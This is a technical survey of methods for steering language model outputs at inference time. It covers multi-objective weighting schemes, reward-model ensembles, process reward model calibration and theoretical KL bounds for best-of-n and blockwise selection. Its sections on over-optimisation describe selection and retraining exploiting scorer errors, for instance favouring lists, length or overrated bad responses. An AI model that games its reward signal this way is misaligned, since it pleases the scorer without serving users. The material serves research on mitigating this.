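On a graph with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other, B lies just inside the straight line from A to C. Choosing A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time would give the same average helpfulness as B (0.6) and slightly better average harmlessness (0.54). Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, note that maximising a weighted sum finds the convex Pareto front, the part of the front that no such mixture can beat. But a user who asks one question gets only one response, and may well prefer B to a random choice between a response that scores 0.3 for harmlessness and one that scores 0.4 for helpfulness.

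Token reweighting is less rigid because it draws at random. If the base model were equally likely to write A, B and C, equal weights at β = 2 would give them probabilities of 36%, 32% and 32%. B can still be drawn, but no choice of weights can give it the highest combined score.

### Worst-case weights

RMOD, the method of Son and colleagues, sets the weights itself instead of asking the user for them. At each step, it searches for the weights that give the guided system its worst score, then uses them to guide the text. This is meant to keep any important objective from scoring too low. For example, safety should always be considered, but a model that refuses to give any information isn't useful.

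They set this up as a game between the guided distribution π and the weights w:

maximise over π, minimise over w: β Σ wₘ Eπ[Vₘ] − KL(π, p)

Here Eπ[Vₘ] is objective m's average value when the next block comes from π, and the last term is the KL divergence from the base model. For a fixed π, the minimizing w puts all the weight on the objective with the lowest average value. Solving the game therefore means choosing π to maximize the lowest average value minus the KL penalty.

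The expression is linear in w and concave in π, so a standard theorem lets the two steps change places without changing the answer. For any fixed w, the best π is then the weighted-sum formula given above. Substituting that formula leaves a problem with only the weights as unknowns:

minimise over w: ln Σ p(z) exp( β Σ wₘ Vₘ(z) )

This problem has only M unknowns and is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Son and colleagues show that at the solution, all objectives with positive weight have the same average value, and any objective with zero weight has an average at least as high.

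Summing over every possible block is impossible, so RMOD works with a sample:

1. Sample K blocks of B tokens from the base model.
2. Compute every objective's value for every block.
3. Set all M weights to 1/M.
4. Multiply each weight wₘ by exp(−η gₘ), where η is a step size and gₘ = Σ p(zₖ) exp(β Σ wⱼ Vⱼ(zₖ)) β wₘ Vₘ(zₖ), with the outer sum running over the K blocks. Do this a fixed number of times.
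5. Keep the block with the highest weighted sum under the final weights.
6. Append it to the prefix and start again with equal weights, until the response ends.

If the values are positive, an objective that scores well has a larger g and loses weight faster, so weight moves towards objectives that score lower. The fourth step reuses the scores from the second, so it needs no further model calls. In one response that Son and colleagues analyse, truthfulness had most of the weight in the first two blocks, and safety gained weight in the last two.

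The fifth step loses part of what the game achieves. Suppose A, B and C are the sampled blocks, equally likely, with β = 10. The exact solution puts a weight of 0.35 on helpfulness and 0.65 on harmlessness, and its guided distribution chooses A 21% of the time, B 28% and C 51%. Both objectives then average 0.56, which is better than B's minimum of 0.5. However, RMOD picks the block with the highest weighted sum instead of drawing from this distribution. That block is C, at 0.60 against 0.53 for B and 0.51 for A, and its lower score is 0.4. Other weights could have led to A, but none could have led to B, because the last step still maximizes a weighted sum. With 16 candidates, as in most of the RMOD experiments, some other well-balanced block is more likely to lie on the outer edge of the front, so the loss may often be small.

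The loop in the fourth step doesn't solve the convex problem exactly either. As printed, it never makes the weights add up to 1. Rescaling them after each update would still not give the right solution, because the weights would stop changing when weight times average value was the same for every objective, whereas the solution requires the average values themselves to be equal. The update also multiplies each block's term by its base-model probability, even though sampling has already made likely blocks more common.

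These details may explain why the reported weights respond to β differently from the exact solution in the example. Son and colleagues report that a small β leaves the weights nearly equal and a large β concentrates them on the worst objective. The exact solution does the opposite, with all the weight on harmlessness at β = 2 and 35% of it on helpfulness at β = 10. The loop starts from equal weights and takes smaller steps when β is small, which would keep the weights nearly equal. RMOD is probably best understood as a rule of thumb that shifts weight towards lagging objectives, and it has to be justified more by experiments than by the game.

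A more general weakness of worst-case rules is that the lowest-scoring objective controls the choice even if it is irrelevant. If one scorer measures humour and the user asks for a sorting function, humour will probably score lowest for every candidate. The software would then choose the code with the funniest comments, or choose based on noise in the humour scores. Worst-case rules suit a short list of objectives that all matter for every prompt.

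### Thresholds

A user may want one objective as high as possible and only need the others to be good enough. Chehade and colleagues take this idea from Herbert Simon's work on satisficing, his term for settling for an option that meets an acceptable standard instead of searching for the best. They maximise a primary objective, such as helpfulness, while each of the others has to reach a threshold cₘ:

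maximise over π: Eπ[V₁] − (1/β) KL(π, p)  
subject to: Eπ[Vₘ] ≥ cₘ for every other objective m

To support the idea, they collected responses from a 7-billion-parameter model to prompts from a safety dataset, sorted them into six bins by harmlessness score on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which ones were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses scoring −12 or more to be harmless, and they conclude that a threshold of −12 is enough. A developer can find such a threshold for any scorer by comparing its scores with human or model judgements, which is easier than deciding how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth. But up to one in ten responses that meet the −12 threshold may still be harmful, and someone who finds that rate unacceptable would need a higher threshold.

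The solution is again a weighted sum, except that the software sets the weights:

π(z) = p(z) exp( β [ V₁(z) + Σ λₘ Vₘ(z) ] ) / total

Each λₘ is a Lagrange multiplier, a number that measures how hard the threshold pulls on the choice. It is zero if the objective clears its threshold without help and grows as the threshold becomes harder to meet. Solving for the multipliers exactly at every token would take too long, so Chehade and colleagues use a quadratic approximation with a direct solution. For one threshold, it amounts to

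λ ≈ (c − mean) / (β × variance)

or zero if that is negative. The mean and variance are those of the harmlessness values when the software guides for helpfulness alone.

Suppose A, B and C are equally likely under the base model, β = 2 and the harmlessness threshold is 0.65. Guidance for helpfulness alone gives an average harmlessness of 0.434 with a variance of 0.0242, so λ ≈ 0.216 / 0.0484, or about 4.5. With this multiplier, the guided system chooses A 6% of the time, B 19% and C 75%. Average harmlessness is 0.64, just short of the threshold, because the multiplier is approximate. With the exact multiplier, about 4.9, 21% of choices would still be A or B, which are both below 0.65. The threshold applies to the average, so it limits how often bad responses occur but doesn't rule them out.

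If the threshold were 0.75, no mixture of the three could meet it. The approximate formula would still return a multiplier of about 6.5, with no indication that the constraint had failed.

The stricter version, which picks C in the opening example, discards every candidate below the harmlessness threshold and takes the most helpful of the rest. Each chosen candidate therefore meets the threshold, as far as the scorer is right, but the method needs a fallback for steps where no candidate passes. Near the threshold, a tiny difference in harmlessness can also override a large difference in helpfulness. For example, a candidate with a harmlessness of 0.649 and a helpfulness of 0.9 loses to one with scores of 0.651 and 0.1.

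Ji and colleagues (2025) combine a reward with a constraint on a separate cost. According to Carleton and colleagues, the method's value model estimates both how good a prefix is and how likely it is to end in a violation. In the paper's title, *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, "almost surely" is the mathematical term for "with probability 1", which is a much stronger aim than an acceptable average.

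### A game between the objectives

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, argue that a fixed weighted sum hides conflicts between objectives by combining their scores into one number too early. Their alternative, CAGE, draws on the economic concept of common agency, in which several parties offer payments to influence one agent, as when competing manufacturers pay the same shop to promote their products.

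In CAGE, each objective is a player and the base model is the agent. For every candidate token z, player m offers an incentive yₘ(z) between 0 and wₘqₘ(z), where qₘ(z) is the objective's score for the token. The guided probabilities follow from the total offer:

π(z) = p(z) exp( β Σ yₘ(z) ) / total

Player m's payoff is Σ π(z) [ wₘqₘ(z) − yₘ(z) ], its weighted score minus what it pays. A larger offer makes a token more likely but costs more whenever that token comes up. The software looks for an equilibrium, a set of offers that no player would want to change alone:

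1. Start with some initial offers from every player and compute the guided probabilities.
2. For each player in turn, hold the other players' previous offers fixed and use a numerical solver to find the offers that maximise its payoff.
3. Compute the new total offer and the new probabilities.
4. Repeat until the solution settles, or report that there is no equilibrium if the loop reaches its limit first.

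As an extra condition, the base model's probabilities change only if the total offer makes up for the divergence from them.

Chen and colleagues prove that the equilibrium probabilities are unique. They also prove that, if the loop converges, it ends at a point where small changes bring no first-order improvement. This result doesn't show that the loop will converge. Another of their theorems describes the equilibrium as the π that maximises

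Σ π(z) Σ wₘqₘ(z) − (M/β) KL(π, p) − (M/β) max ln( p(z)/π(z) )

The first term is the ordinary weighted sum. The second is the usual KL penalty multiplied by the number of objectives, and the third penalises the largest cut to any candidate's probability. CAGE is therefore a weighted sum with penalties for changing the candidates' probabilities, so high helpfulness can still make up for low harmlessness. The third term may help when a scorer wrongly rates a good token near zero, because it discourages a large cut to that token's probability.

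Guidance can be much weaker in the game than under ordinary reweighting. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and each of two objectives has a weighted score of 0.5 for the first token and 0 for the second. At β = 2, ordinary reweighting raises the first token's probability to 88%, but in the game it stays at 50%. If one player offered 0.01 for the first token, the token's probability would rise by about 0.005, which is worth 0.0025 to that player. But the player would pay the 0.01 about half the time, for an expected cost of about 0.005. Neither player offers anything until β exceeds 4.

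If one player held both scores, it would start making offers once β exceeded 2. With two players, each bears the full cost of its own offers but shares the benefit with the other, so each has an incentive to wait for the other to make offers. Dividing one objective into two similar ones therefore weakens the guidance towards both. For the same reason, a given β has a different strength in CAGE than in a weighted sum, so a fair comparison needs to test several values of β for each method.

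CAGE also requires non-negative scores, because offers must lie between zero and the weighted score. Log-probabilities are never positive, so they would have to be shifted first, and the size of the shift would affect how much each player could offer.

### What is lost by combining predictions

All of these rules are simplest to apply to complete responses, whose scores are known. During generation, the software combines forecasts of those scores, and forecasting each score separately leaves out how the scores are related. The following arithmetic is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers.

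Suppose a prefix has two equally likely endings, one with rewards of (1, 0) for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other with (0, 1). Its expected values are (0.5, 0.5). A second prefix always ends with (0.45, 0.45). The highest-minimum rule, which selects the prefix whose lowest expected value is highest, keeps the first prefix because 0.5 is greater than 0.45, even though both of its endings score 0 on one objective. Taking the lower reward of each ending before averaging would give 0 for the first prefix and 0.45 for the second.

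A threshold on expected harmlessness also ignores how much the scores of possible endings vary. On the scale from −36 to 0, a prefix whose endings score −2 half of the time and −22 the other half has an expected harmlessness of −12. It meets the threshold of −12, even though half of its endings score well below that.

A developer could avoid this by training one value model to predict the quantity the rule uses, such as the lower of the two rewards or the probability of missing a threshold. However, the developer would need to train a new model for a different rule or threshold. The violation predictor that Carleton and colleagues attribute to Ji and colleagues is a step toward this approach.

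Weighted sums avoid the problem if the value models predict expected reward under the unguided base model. With equal weights, both endings of the uncertain prefix have a combined reward of 0.5, and the weighted sum of the expected values is also 0.5.

The agreement breaks down for V*, the value that allows for continued guidance. As the previous section explained, V* is the right quantity for one objective, and retraining on guided responses is meant to approach it. For a weighted combination, the correct value is

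V*(combined) = (1/β) ln E[ exp( β Σ wₘ rₘ ) ]

where rₘ is the finished response's reward on objective m. Hölder's inequality says that the expected value of a product of powers, with exponents that add up to 1, is at most the product of the expected values raised to those powers. Applied to exp(βrₘ) with exponents wₘ, it gives

V*(combined) ≤ Σ wₘ V*ₘ

The weighted sum of separate values is thus an upper bound on the correct combined value. For the uncertain prefix at β = 2, each objective's own V* is ½ ln((e² + 1)/2), or 0.72, so their weighted sum is also 0.72, while the correct combined value is 0.5. A prefix that always ends with (0.6, 0.6) has a value of 0.6 by either calculation. The weighted sum is therefore higher for the uncertain prefix (0.72 against 0.6), even though the certain prefix has the higher correct value (0.6 against 0.5).

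The error comes from combining values that depend on incompatible endings. Helpfulness and harmlessness can both have a high V* because guidance could steer towards either a helpful ending or a harmless one, but the response can have only one ending. The gap grows with β and reaches 0.43 at β = 10. It disappears if each ending is equally good for every objective, so it is largest when objectives conflict, which is also when users most need the weights.

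This affects MAVIS because Carleton and colleagues derive the product of single-objective distributions for whole responses, where it is exact, and then propose the weighted sum of token values by analogy. Their retraining corrects the undervaluing of rare good endings for each objective separately, but it can make the combined value too high for prefixes that keep conflicting options open. How often real prefixes resemble the uncertain one has to be measured. A response to the wasp question can usually be both safe and useful, so the gap there would be small.

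### Cheaper substitutes

Separate scorers multiply the number of scorer calls, so several methods try to get the effect of a combination from fewer models.

PARM, as Carleton and colleagues describe it, trains a single token-level reward model that takes the user's weights as an input. The model outputs one combined score for whatever weights it receives, but adding an objective means retraining it. Because it doesn't output a separate score for each objective, the software can't apply a highest-minimum rule or per-objective thresholds.

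A model with a shared body and one output per objective keeps the scores separate. Son and colleagues built their value models this way, replacing the last layer of a reward model with two or five outputs. To save resources, Carleton and colleagues trained one small model with three outputs to imitate their value models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and they acknowledge that it loses some accuracy.

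Xie and colleagues merge models instead. They start with a value model for each objective and average the models' parameters, the numbers set by training, in proportions that depend on the user's weights for the objectives. This produces a single value model of the usual size, but its predictions can differ from the average of the original models' predictions. For example, suppose a scorer multiplies its input by a and then by b. One model has a = 1 and b = 3, and another has a = 3 and b = 1, so both turn an input of 1 into 3, and their average prediction is also 3. Averaging their parameters equally gives a = b = 2, so the merged model outputs 4.

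Merging works better if the models share an architecture and a starting point and have not moved far apart in training. The models should have linear mode connectivity, meaning that performance stays good at every point on the straight line between two sets of parameters. Xie and colleagues report finding this property in value models. They also merge several tuned language models to build a different base model for each weighting of the objectives, because they argue that no single base model responds well to every kind of guidance. Their full method therefore doesn't keep one base model frozen, but the value models can be merged without merging the base models.

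Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, do without scorers altogether when generating. Their method, MOD, needs one copy of the language model tuned for each objective. At each position, it raises each copy's probability for a token to the power of that objective's weight, multiplies the results, and takes the token with the highest product:

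next token = the z that maximises π₁(z)^w₁ × π₂(z)^w₂ × … 

Suppose the helpful copy gives "burn", "wait" and "call" probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the harmless copy gives them 0.02, 0.48 and 0.50. With equal weights, the products are 0.10, 0.44 and 0.22, so MOD picks "wait". Because MOD multiplies the probabilities, a very low probability from either copy can nearly rule out an option.

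The rule follows from the formula for whole responses. A copy tuned with a KL penalty ideally gives a response y a probability proportional to p(y) exp(βrₘ(y)). If the weights add up to 1, raising each copy's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives a value proportional to p(y) exp(β Σ wₘrₘ(y)), which is the ideal distribution for the combined reward. MOD therefore needs no reward models at this stage. A weight can be negative, which steers the output away from what that copy learned, as long as the weights still add up to 1. The copies can differ in size but must split text into the same tokens.

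However, MOD makes the same error as adding up V* values when it chooses one token at a time, because an ideally tuned copy's next-token probabilities already depend on its own V*. Suppose two tokens are equally likely under the base model. One leads to the uncertain prefix above, and the other guarantees rewards of (0.6, 0.6). At β = 2, each tuned copy gives the uncertain token a probability of 56%, so MOD chooses it. The ideal distribution for the combined reward would give that token only 45%. Shi and colleagues present choosing one token at a time as an efficient approximation to their result for whole responses, with little loss of performance.

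Xie and colleagues object that MOD's output depends heavily on how good the tuned copies are and that running several full language models takes extra memory and time. Shi and colleagues reduce the memory needed by storing the tuned copies as small sets of adjustments to one shared model. MOD makes most sense for someone who already has the tuned copies, since guiding a frozen model was meant to avoid training a copy for each objective.

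## Using several scorers for the same objective

A second scorer for the same objective is meant to catch the first one's mistakes, and the need for it grows with the number of candidates.

### Why selection favours overestimates

Suppose two responses to the wasp question are both worth 7 out of 10, and the scorer's mark for each is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. At least one response gets an 8 three times in four, and the software returns it. The winning mark averages 7.5, although the response is always worth 7. With four responses, the average is 7.9. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the winning mark is too high by an average of 0.6 points with two responses, 1.0 with four, 1.8 with 16 and 2.3 with 64.

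The user loses nothing in this example, since the candidates are equally good. Users are harmed when bad responses get very high scores. Suppose that one response in a hundred is worth 2 but scores 10, and the others are worth about 7 and never score above 9. Best-of-n returns the bad response whenever the sample contains one, which happens 4% of the time at n = 4, 47% at n = 64 and 92% at n = 256. As n grows, the average score of the returned response rises while its average quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

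### Mean, minimum and penalised mean

A group of scorers for one objective is called an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of turning its M scores into one:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the M scores
- the mean minus γ times the variance of the scores, where γ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement

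In the following invented example, three harmlessness scorers mark two candidates, and γ is 0.5.

| Candidate | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 5 | 7.0 | 5 | 4.7 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6 | 6.6 |

The mean picks A because of a single high score, whereas the other two rules pick B. Coste and colleagues call the minimum and the penalised mean conservative for this reason. With the minimum, a response's score stays low if even one scorer does not overrate it, but a good response also gets a low score if one scorer underrates it.

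The conservative rules, like the highest-minimum rule for different objectives, need scores with a common zero, which training on pairs does not provide. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore add a small term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. They also subtract the standard deviation instead of the variance. The advantage is that doubling every score then doubles both the mean and the penalty, whereas a variance penalty would quadruple.

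### Independent and shared errors

If M scorers have independent errors, each with variance σ², the sum of their errors has variance Mσ². Dividing the sum by M divides its variance by M², so the variance of the mean is σ²/M. Averaging four scorers therefore halves the standard deviation of the error, and the expected overestimate for the best of 16 equally good candidates falls from 1.8 points to 0.9.

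Scorers for the same objective rarely make independent errors. If the people who labelled the training pairs tended to prefer longer answers, every reward model trained on those pairs can learn to overrate length. Reward models built from the same pretrained network also start with the same representation of the text, so they are likely to confuse the same things. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is

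σ² [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/M ]

With ρ = 0.5, four scorers reduce the overestimate only from 1.8 to 1.4, and no number of scorers can bring it below 1.25. Penalising disagreement does not reduce the part that remains, because it is the same in every scorer. In the example of the bad response that scores 10, if only one of five scorers makes the mistake, the response gets a mean of 3.6 and loses. If all five make it, the response wins under all three rules.

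### Ensembles in best-of-n

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They had it label pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter base model, then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labelled pairs, each with a different random seed. In one version they flipped a quarter of the labels, to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree. They then ran best-of-n on 1,000 prompts with n as high as 12,500, which took about 700 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

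With clean labels, the large model's final scores were about 30% higher with each of the three rules than with a single reward model on average. With noisy labels, they were about 75% higher. These percentages mean little because a reward model's scores have no natural zero, but the gain was clearly larger when the scorers were worse. The minimum and the penalised mean showed no over-optimisation at any n, but the mean did over-optimise with noisy labels. Using five scorers instead of four added little.

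Random label flips are a favourable test for an ensemble because they do not train the scorers to follow a consistent wrong rule, such as preferring longer answers. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels for two of their three tasks, and also varied how much the scorers had in common. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed among the five. They then fine-tuned each network five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size, with almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs.

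The reward models nevertheless chose differently. On a summarisation task, two of the largest ones from different pretraining runs picked the same summary out of 16 only 40% of the time, and two from the same run did so 57% of the time. Eisenstein and colleagues also had one reward model choose the best of n summaries and the others score its choice:

| n | Score from the model that chose | Models from the same pretraining run | Models from other pretraining runs |
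|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

The gap between the first and last columns of scores grows from 0.15 at n = 2 to 0.53 at n = 64, as expected from the example of noisy marks. Scoring with models from the same pretraining run reveals less than half of that gap, so those models share much of the chooser's error. The true overestimate may be even larger, since all 25 models learned from the same preference data. However, the outside scores keep rising up to n = 64, so selection was still improving the summaries as measured by those models.

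Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging five scorers helped, and that it helped more when the scorers came from different pretraining runs. They measured how often a larger reward model scored the chosen response higher than one from the unguided model.

| Task | Single scorer | Five scorers, same pretraining run | Five scorers, different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, n = 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
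| Helpfulness, n = 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The larger reward model had been trained on the same preference data, so a repeat of the comparison used a prompted language model that had not seen those data. Both kinds of ensemble again beat single scorers on both tasks, but the difference between the two kinds was significant only for summarisation.

The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum did slightly worse at the largest size (88.3% against 90.0% on summarisation). Coste and colleagues found otherwise with noisy labels, probably because they applied much stronger selection. At n = 64, a conservative rule like the minimum has fewer extreme errors to guard against, and it still discards good responses that one scorer rates poorly.

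Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for errors shared by every scorer in an ensemble. When they retrained the language model against an ensemble instead of selecting from its output, the share of helpful-assistant answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and a model trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers. Every scorer rewarded these patterns, so combining the scores could not remove them. The patterns should be weaker under selection, because retraining can move much further from the base model than best-of-n does at these values of n. Eisenstein and colleagues still conclude that ensembles reduce over-optimisation without eliminating it.

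Pretraining several networks takes a lot of compute, which ensembles can reduce by sharing more of their parts. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output layers did about as well as three separate models when used for retraining. The research overview in *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which scorers with their own small sets of added parameters resisted over-optimisation better than scorers that differed only in the output layer, as the formula for correlated errors would suggest.

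### Verifiers with different instructions

Another way to make errors less alike is to give the scorers different jobs. In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) prompted two commercial language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, to act as 20 verifiers. One might check the arithmetic step by step while another looks for edge cases, and each answers only yes or no. The method returns the response with the most yes votes. Lifshitz and colleagues argue against averaging the scores of reward models trained on different data, partly because the scores may be on different scales, and counting votes avoids that problem.

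The tests covered eight language models at n = 16, using a subset of the verifiers chosen for each subject on separate validation questions. The verifiers gave higher accuracy than a single 8-billion-parameter reward model for seven of the eight language models on competition mathematics and for all eight on a broad knowledge test. On graduate-level science and programming, the verifiers did better about as often as they did worse, and one programming result fell from 51% to 32%. The test sets had only 100 to 300 questions, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

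The verifiers could reason in writing before they voted and the reward model could not, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of using many scorers. A second experiment comes closer by comparing the varied verifiers with repeated calls to the best one. The varied verifiers did better in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by one to three points, and worse in the eighth by six. The number of candidate responses mattered more than the variety of verifiers. With 256 responses per mathematics problem, the vote reached 69%, while the single reward model levelled off at around 61%. At small computing budgets the vote did worse, because calls to the verifiers left less compute for generating candidates.

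### Calibrating process reward models

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, had language models finish each partial solution many times and counted the correct answers to test how well process reward models predict success. The scores were often too high, especially for weaker language models and for harder problems unlike the training data. A process reward model is given the problem and the partial solution but not which model will finish it, so a single score can't be right for both a strong model and a weak one.

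Park and colleagues point out that an overestimate does no harm in best-of-n or beam search if it leaves the ranking unchanged. It does cause harm when the score decides how many candidates to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching a probability C of at least one success takes ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p) attempts, rounded up. For C = 95%, using a score of 0.5 as p gives five attempts. If the true probability is 0.2, five attempts give only a 67% chance of success, and reaching 95% takes 14.

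Park and colleagues replace the last layer of the process reward model with one that predicts quantiles of the success probability, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. They then use a low quantile as a cautious estimate when setting the number of samples. They report that this saved computation while maintaining accuracy.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a process reward model's error into two parts. Suppose the scorer gives a partial solution 0.8, the language model that wrote its training solutions would succeed from there with probability 0.7, and the weaker model now in use would succeed with probability 0.4. The scorer's own error is 0.1, and the mismatch between the two language models adds 0.3. Averaging several scorers can reduce the 0.1, but not the 0.3 if they all learned from the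 stronger model's solutions.

Qiao and colleagues score each prefix with an ensemble and train a small network to estimate which members are reliable for that prefix. They then multiply each member's weight by exp(−score/τ), which gives low scores more weight. A small τ brings the combined score close to the lowest member's score, and a large τ brings it close to the reliability-weighted mean. With two equally reliable members at 0.9 and 0.5 and τ = 0.2, the combined score is 0.55. Qiao and colleagues report more accurate estimates and better selection on reasoning problems that include images. But the combined score cannot be lower than the lowest member's, so the correction has little effect when all the members are too optimistic by the same amount.

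### Ensembles at each step

Most of the evidence for ensembles comes from scoring whole responses, as Coste, Eisenstein and Lifshitz and their colleagues all did. The calibration work scores prefixes but mainly addresses how far to trust the scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) is the closest test of using an ensemble to choose continuations at every step. It used guided beam search with a 7-billion-parameter base model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and sampled eight continuations of each prefix at each step. Its value model had ten output components on one shared network.

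Yu and colleagues let disagreement among the components help a candidate, whereas a conservative rule counts it against the candidate. To choose which prefixes to keep, their method draws a random mixture of the ten components, keeps the candidate that this mixture scores highest, and repeats until it has W different candidates. A candidate on which the components disagree will sometimes score highest, so it may be kept even if its average score is low. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of the final responses was correct.

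| Final responses | Independent sampling | Search with the central prediction | Search with random mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9 | 75.4 | 67.8 |
| 8 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| 16 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 90.5 |

The random mixtures improved results when the search kept many prefixes but worsened them when it kept one. Even with 16 prefixes, they only matched independent sampling, which generates far less text. A search also counts as successful if any response in the final set is correct, so a user who wants one answer still needs a way to identify a correct one. Adding the standard deviation to the mean, which always favours uncertain candidates, did worse than using the central prediction alone. Yu and colleagues say that their method is ineffective on a harder mathematics set, where the value model is poor.

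This experiment measures the effect of keeping uncertain candidates. It does not test whether averaging helps, because the central prediction is already the average of the ten components. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) also uses uncertainty in a beam search, to decide which prefixes to drop and how many continuations to generate from each remaining prefix.

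There are two reasons to expect averaging to help more at each step than on whole responses. First, the improvement applies at every step. In the earlier example of a response with eight parts, selecting with a scorer that had a 20% error rate produced a fully correct response 10% of the time. If an ensemble cut the error rate to 10%, that figure would rise to 26%. Second, repeated selection needs more protection against over-optimisation. Under the KL divergence bound given earlier, choosing among four candidates at each of 13 blocks allows about as much departure from the base model as best-of-n with n = 12,500, the most extreme setting Coste and colleagues tried.

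Combining scorers helps less when they have the same errors, and value models usually have many errors in common. If five value models learn to predict the same reward model's scores, averaging them reduces their prediction errors but keeps all of the reward model's errors. To reduce those too, a developer would need value models trained on different reward models, preferably from different pretraining runs. Reducing noise would still not prevent every failure. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs cases in which beam search fails even with exact V* values.

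Averaging the scores at each step therefore probably gives a modest gain, though this has not been shown. The mean is the safer starting point for blockwise selection, which keeps only one prefix. A conservative rule could discard good openings because early text is hard to score, and the results of Yu and colleagues suggest that favoring uncertain candidates helps only when the search can keep several.

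## What the mathematics guarantees and where step-by-step selection fails

Proofs can show how far selection could move a base model's output in the worst case, and how errors in a scorer's values build up over a long response. Almost all the theorems below assume a single score for each candidate, so applying them to several scorers requires further argument.

### How far selection can move the output

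Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-n as exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is only an upper bound. The formula comes from the ranks described earlier, which are uniform between 0 and 1 for a random response. The best of n has a rank v with density nvⁿ⁻¹, and the divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

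∫₀¹ nvⁿ⁻¹ ln(nvⁿ⁻¹) dv = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The integral treats ranks as continuous, but a language model has a finite number of possible responses, and each takes up an interval of ranks. The integral therefore counts a shift from the bottom of an interval to its top as divergence, although both ends are the same response, so the true divergence is lower.

The difference between the formula and the actual divergence is tiny for long text. If no response has a probability above δ, the difference is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, or about 0.0005 nats for n = 16 and δ of one in a million. For short answers, the difference can be large. With two equally likely responses, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at n of about 20 when a 9-billion-parameter model answered questions such as "What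 is the capital of France?"

The blockwise bound given earlier is the best-of-n formula, with K in place of n, multiplied by the number of blocks. Beirami and colleagues prove it for the expected number of blocks in a guided response, so a scorer that favours long answers raises the bound. The proof assumes the K candidates for each block are independent draws from the base model, but the bound holds regardless of how the scorer obtains its values for prefixes. The table applies the bound to a response of 16 blocks, such as 512 tokens in blocks of 32.

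| Candidates | Bound for whole responses (nats) | Bound for 16 blocks (nats) | Whole responses needed for the same bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 3.1 | 59 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 10.2 | 72,000 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 29.4 | 15 trillion |

The last row can be read as a measure of how rare a response step-by-step selection can find. With K = 16, the base model generates as many tokens as 16 whole responses contain, but the result may be text that best-of-n would need trillions of samples to find. In a harder version of the earlier eight-part example, a good response has 16 parts, and the base model gets each right a quarter of the time. With a perfect scorer and 16 candidates for each part, all 16 parts are right 85% of the time. Best-of-n would need about 8 billion responses to match that rate.

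In the same row, the output can diverge from the base model by up to about 21 nats. That is worthwhile with a perfect scorer, but a scorer that ranked blocks by an irrelevant property, such as the number of commas, could move the output just as far without improving it. These values are upper bounds, so the actual divergence may be smaller.

The KL bounds also cover several scorers. A weighted sum, a mean or a minimum gives each candidate one score, so the theorems apply directly. They don't apply directly to RMOD, which sets its weights based on the candidates, but the bounds still hold. The output can come from a group of blocks with total base probability u only if at least one of the K draws falls in that group, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − u)ᴷ. Best-of-K already reaches this limit for the top-ranked group of every size, so its bound also holds for any other way of choosing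 one of K candidates, including RMOD's. The blockwise theorem doesn't cover guided beam search, because guided beam search compares candidates with different prefixes.

Beirami and colleagues also compare best-of-n with drawing responses until one passes a fixed score. If 16% of the base model's responses pass, the threshold method takes 6.25 draws on average, diverges from the base model by 1.83 nats, and outscores a random base-model response 92% of the time. Best-of-16 raises this to 94% at almost the same divergence but takes 16 draws. The threshold method therefore uses draws more efficiently, although best-of-n has a higher win rate at the same divergence.

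### Why more samples can make best-of-n worse

Those percentages come from the scorer's own ranking, so they don't show whether the responses are actually better. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the true quality of the chosen response when the reward model is imperfect. It assumes that true quality and the reward model's score lie on the same scale, taken here as 0 to 1, and that the score's root-mean-square error over the base model's responses is ε.

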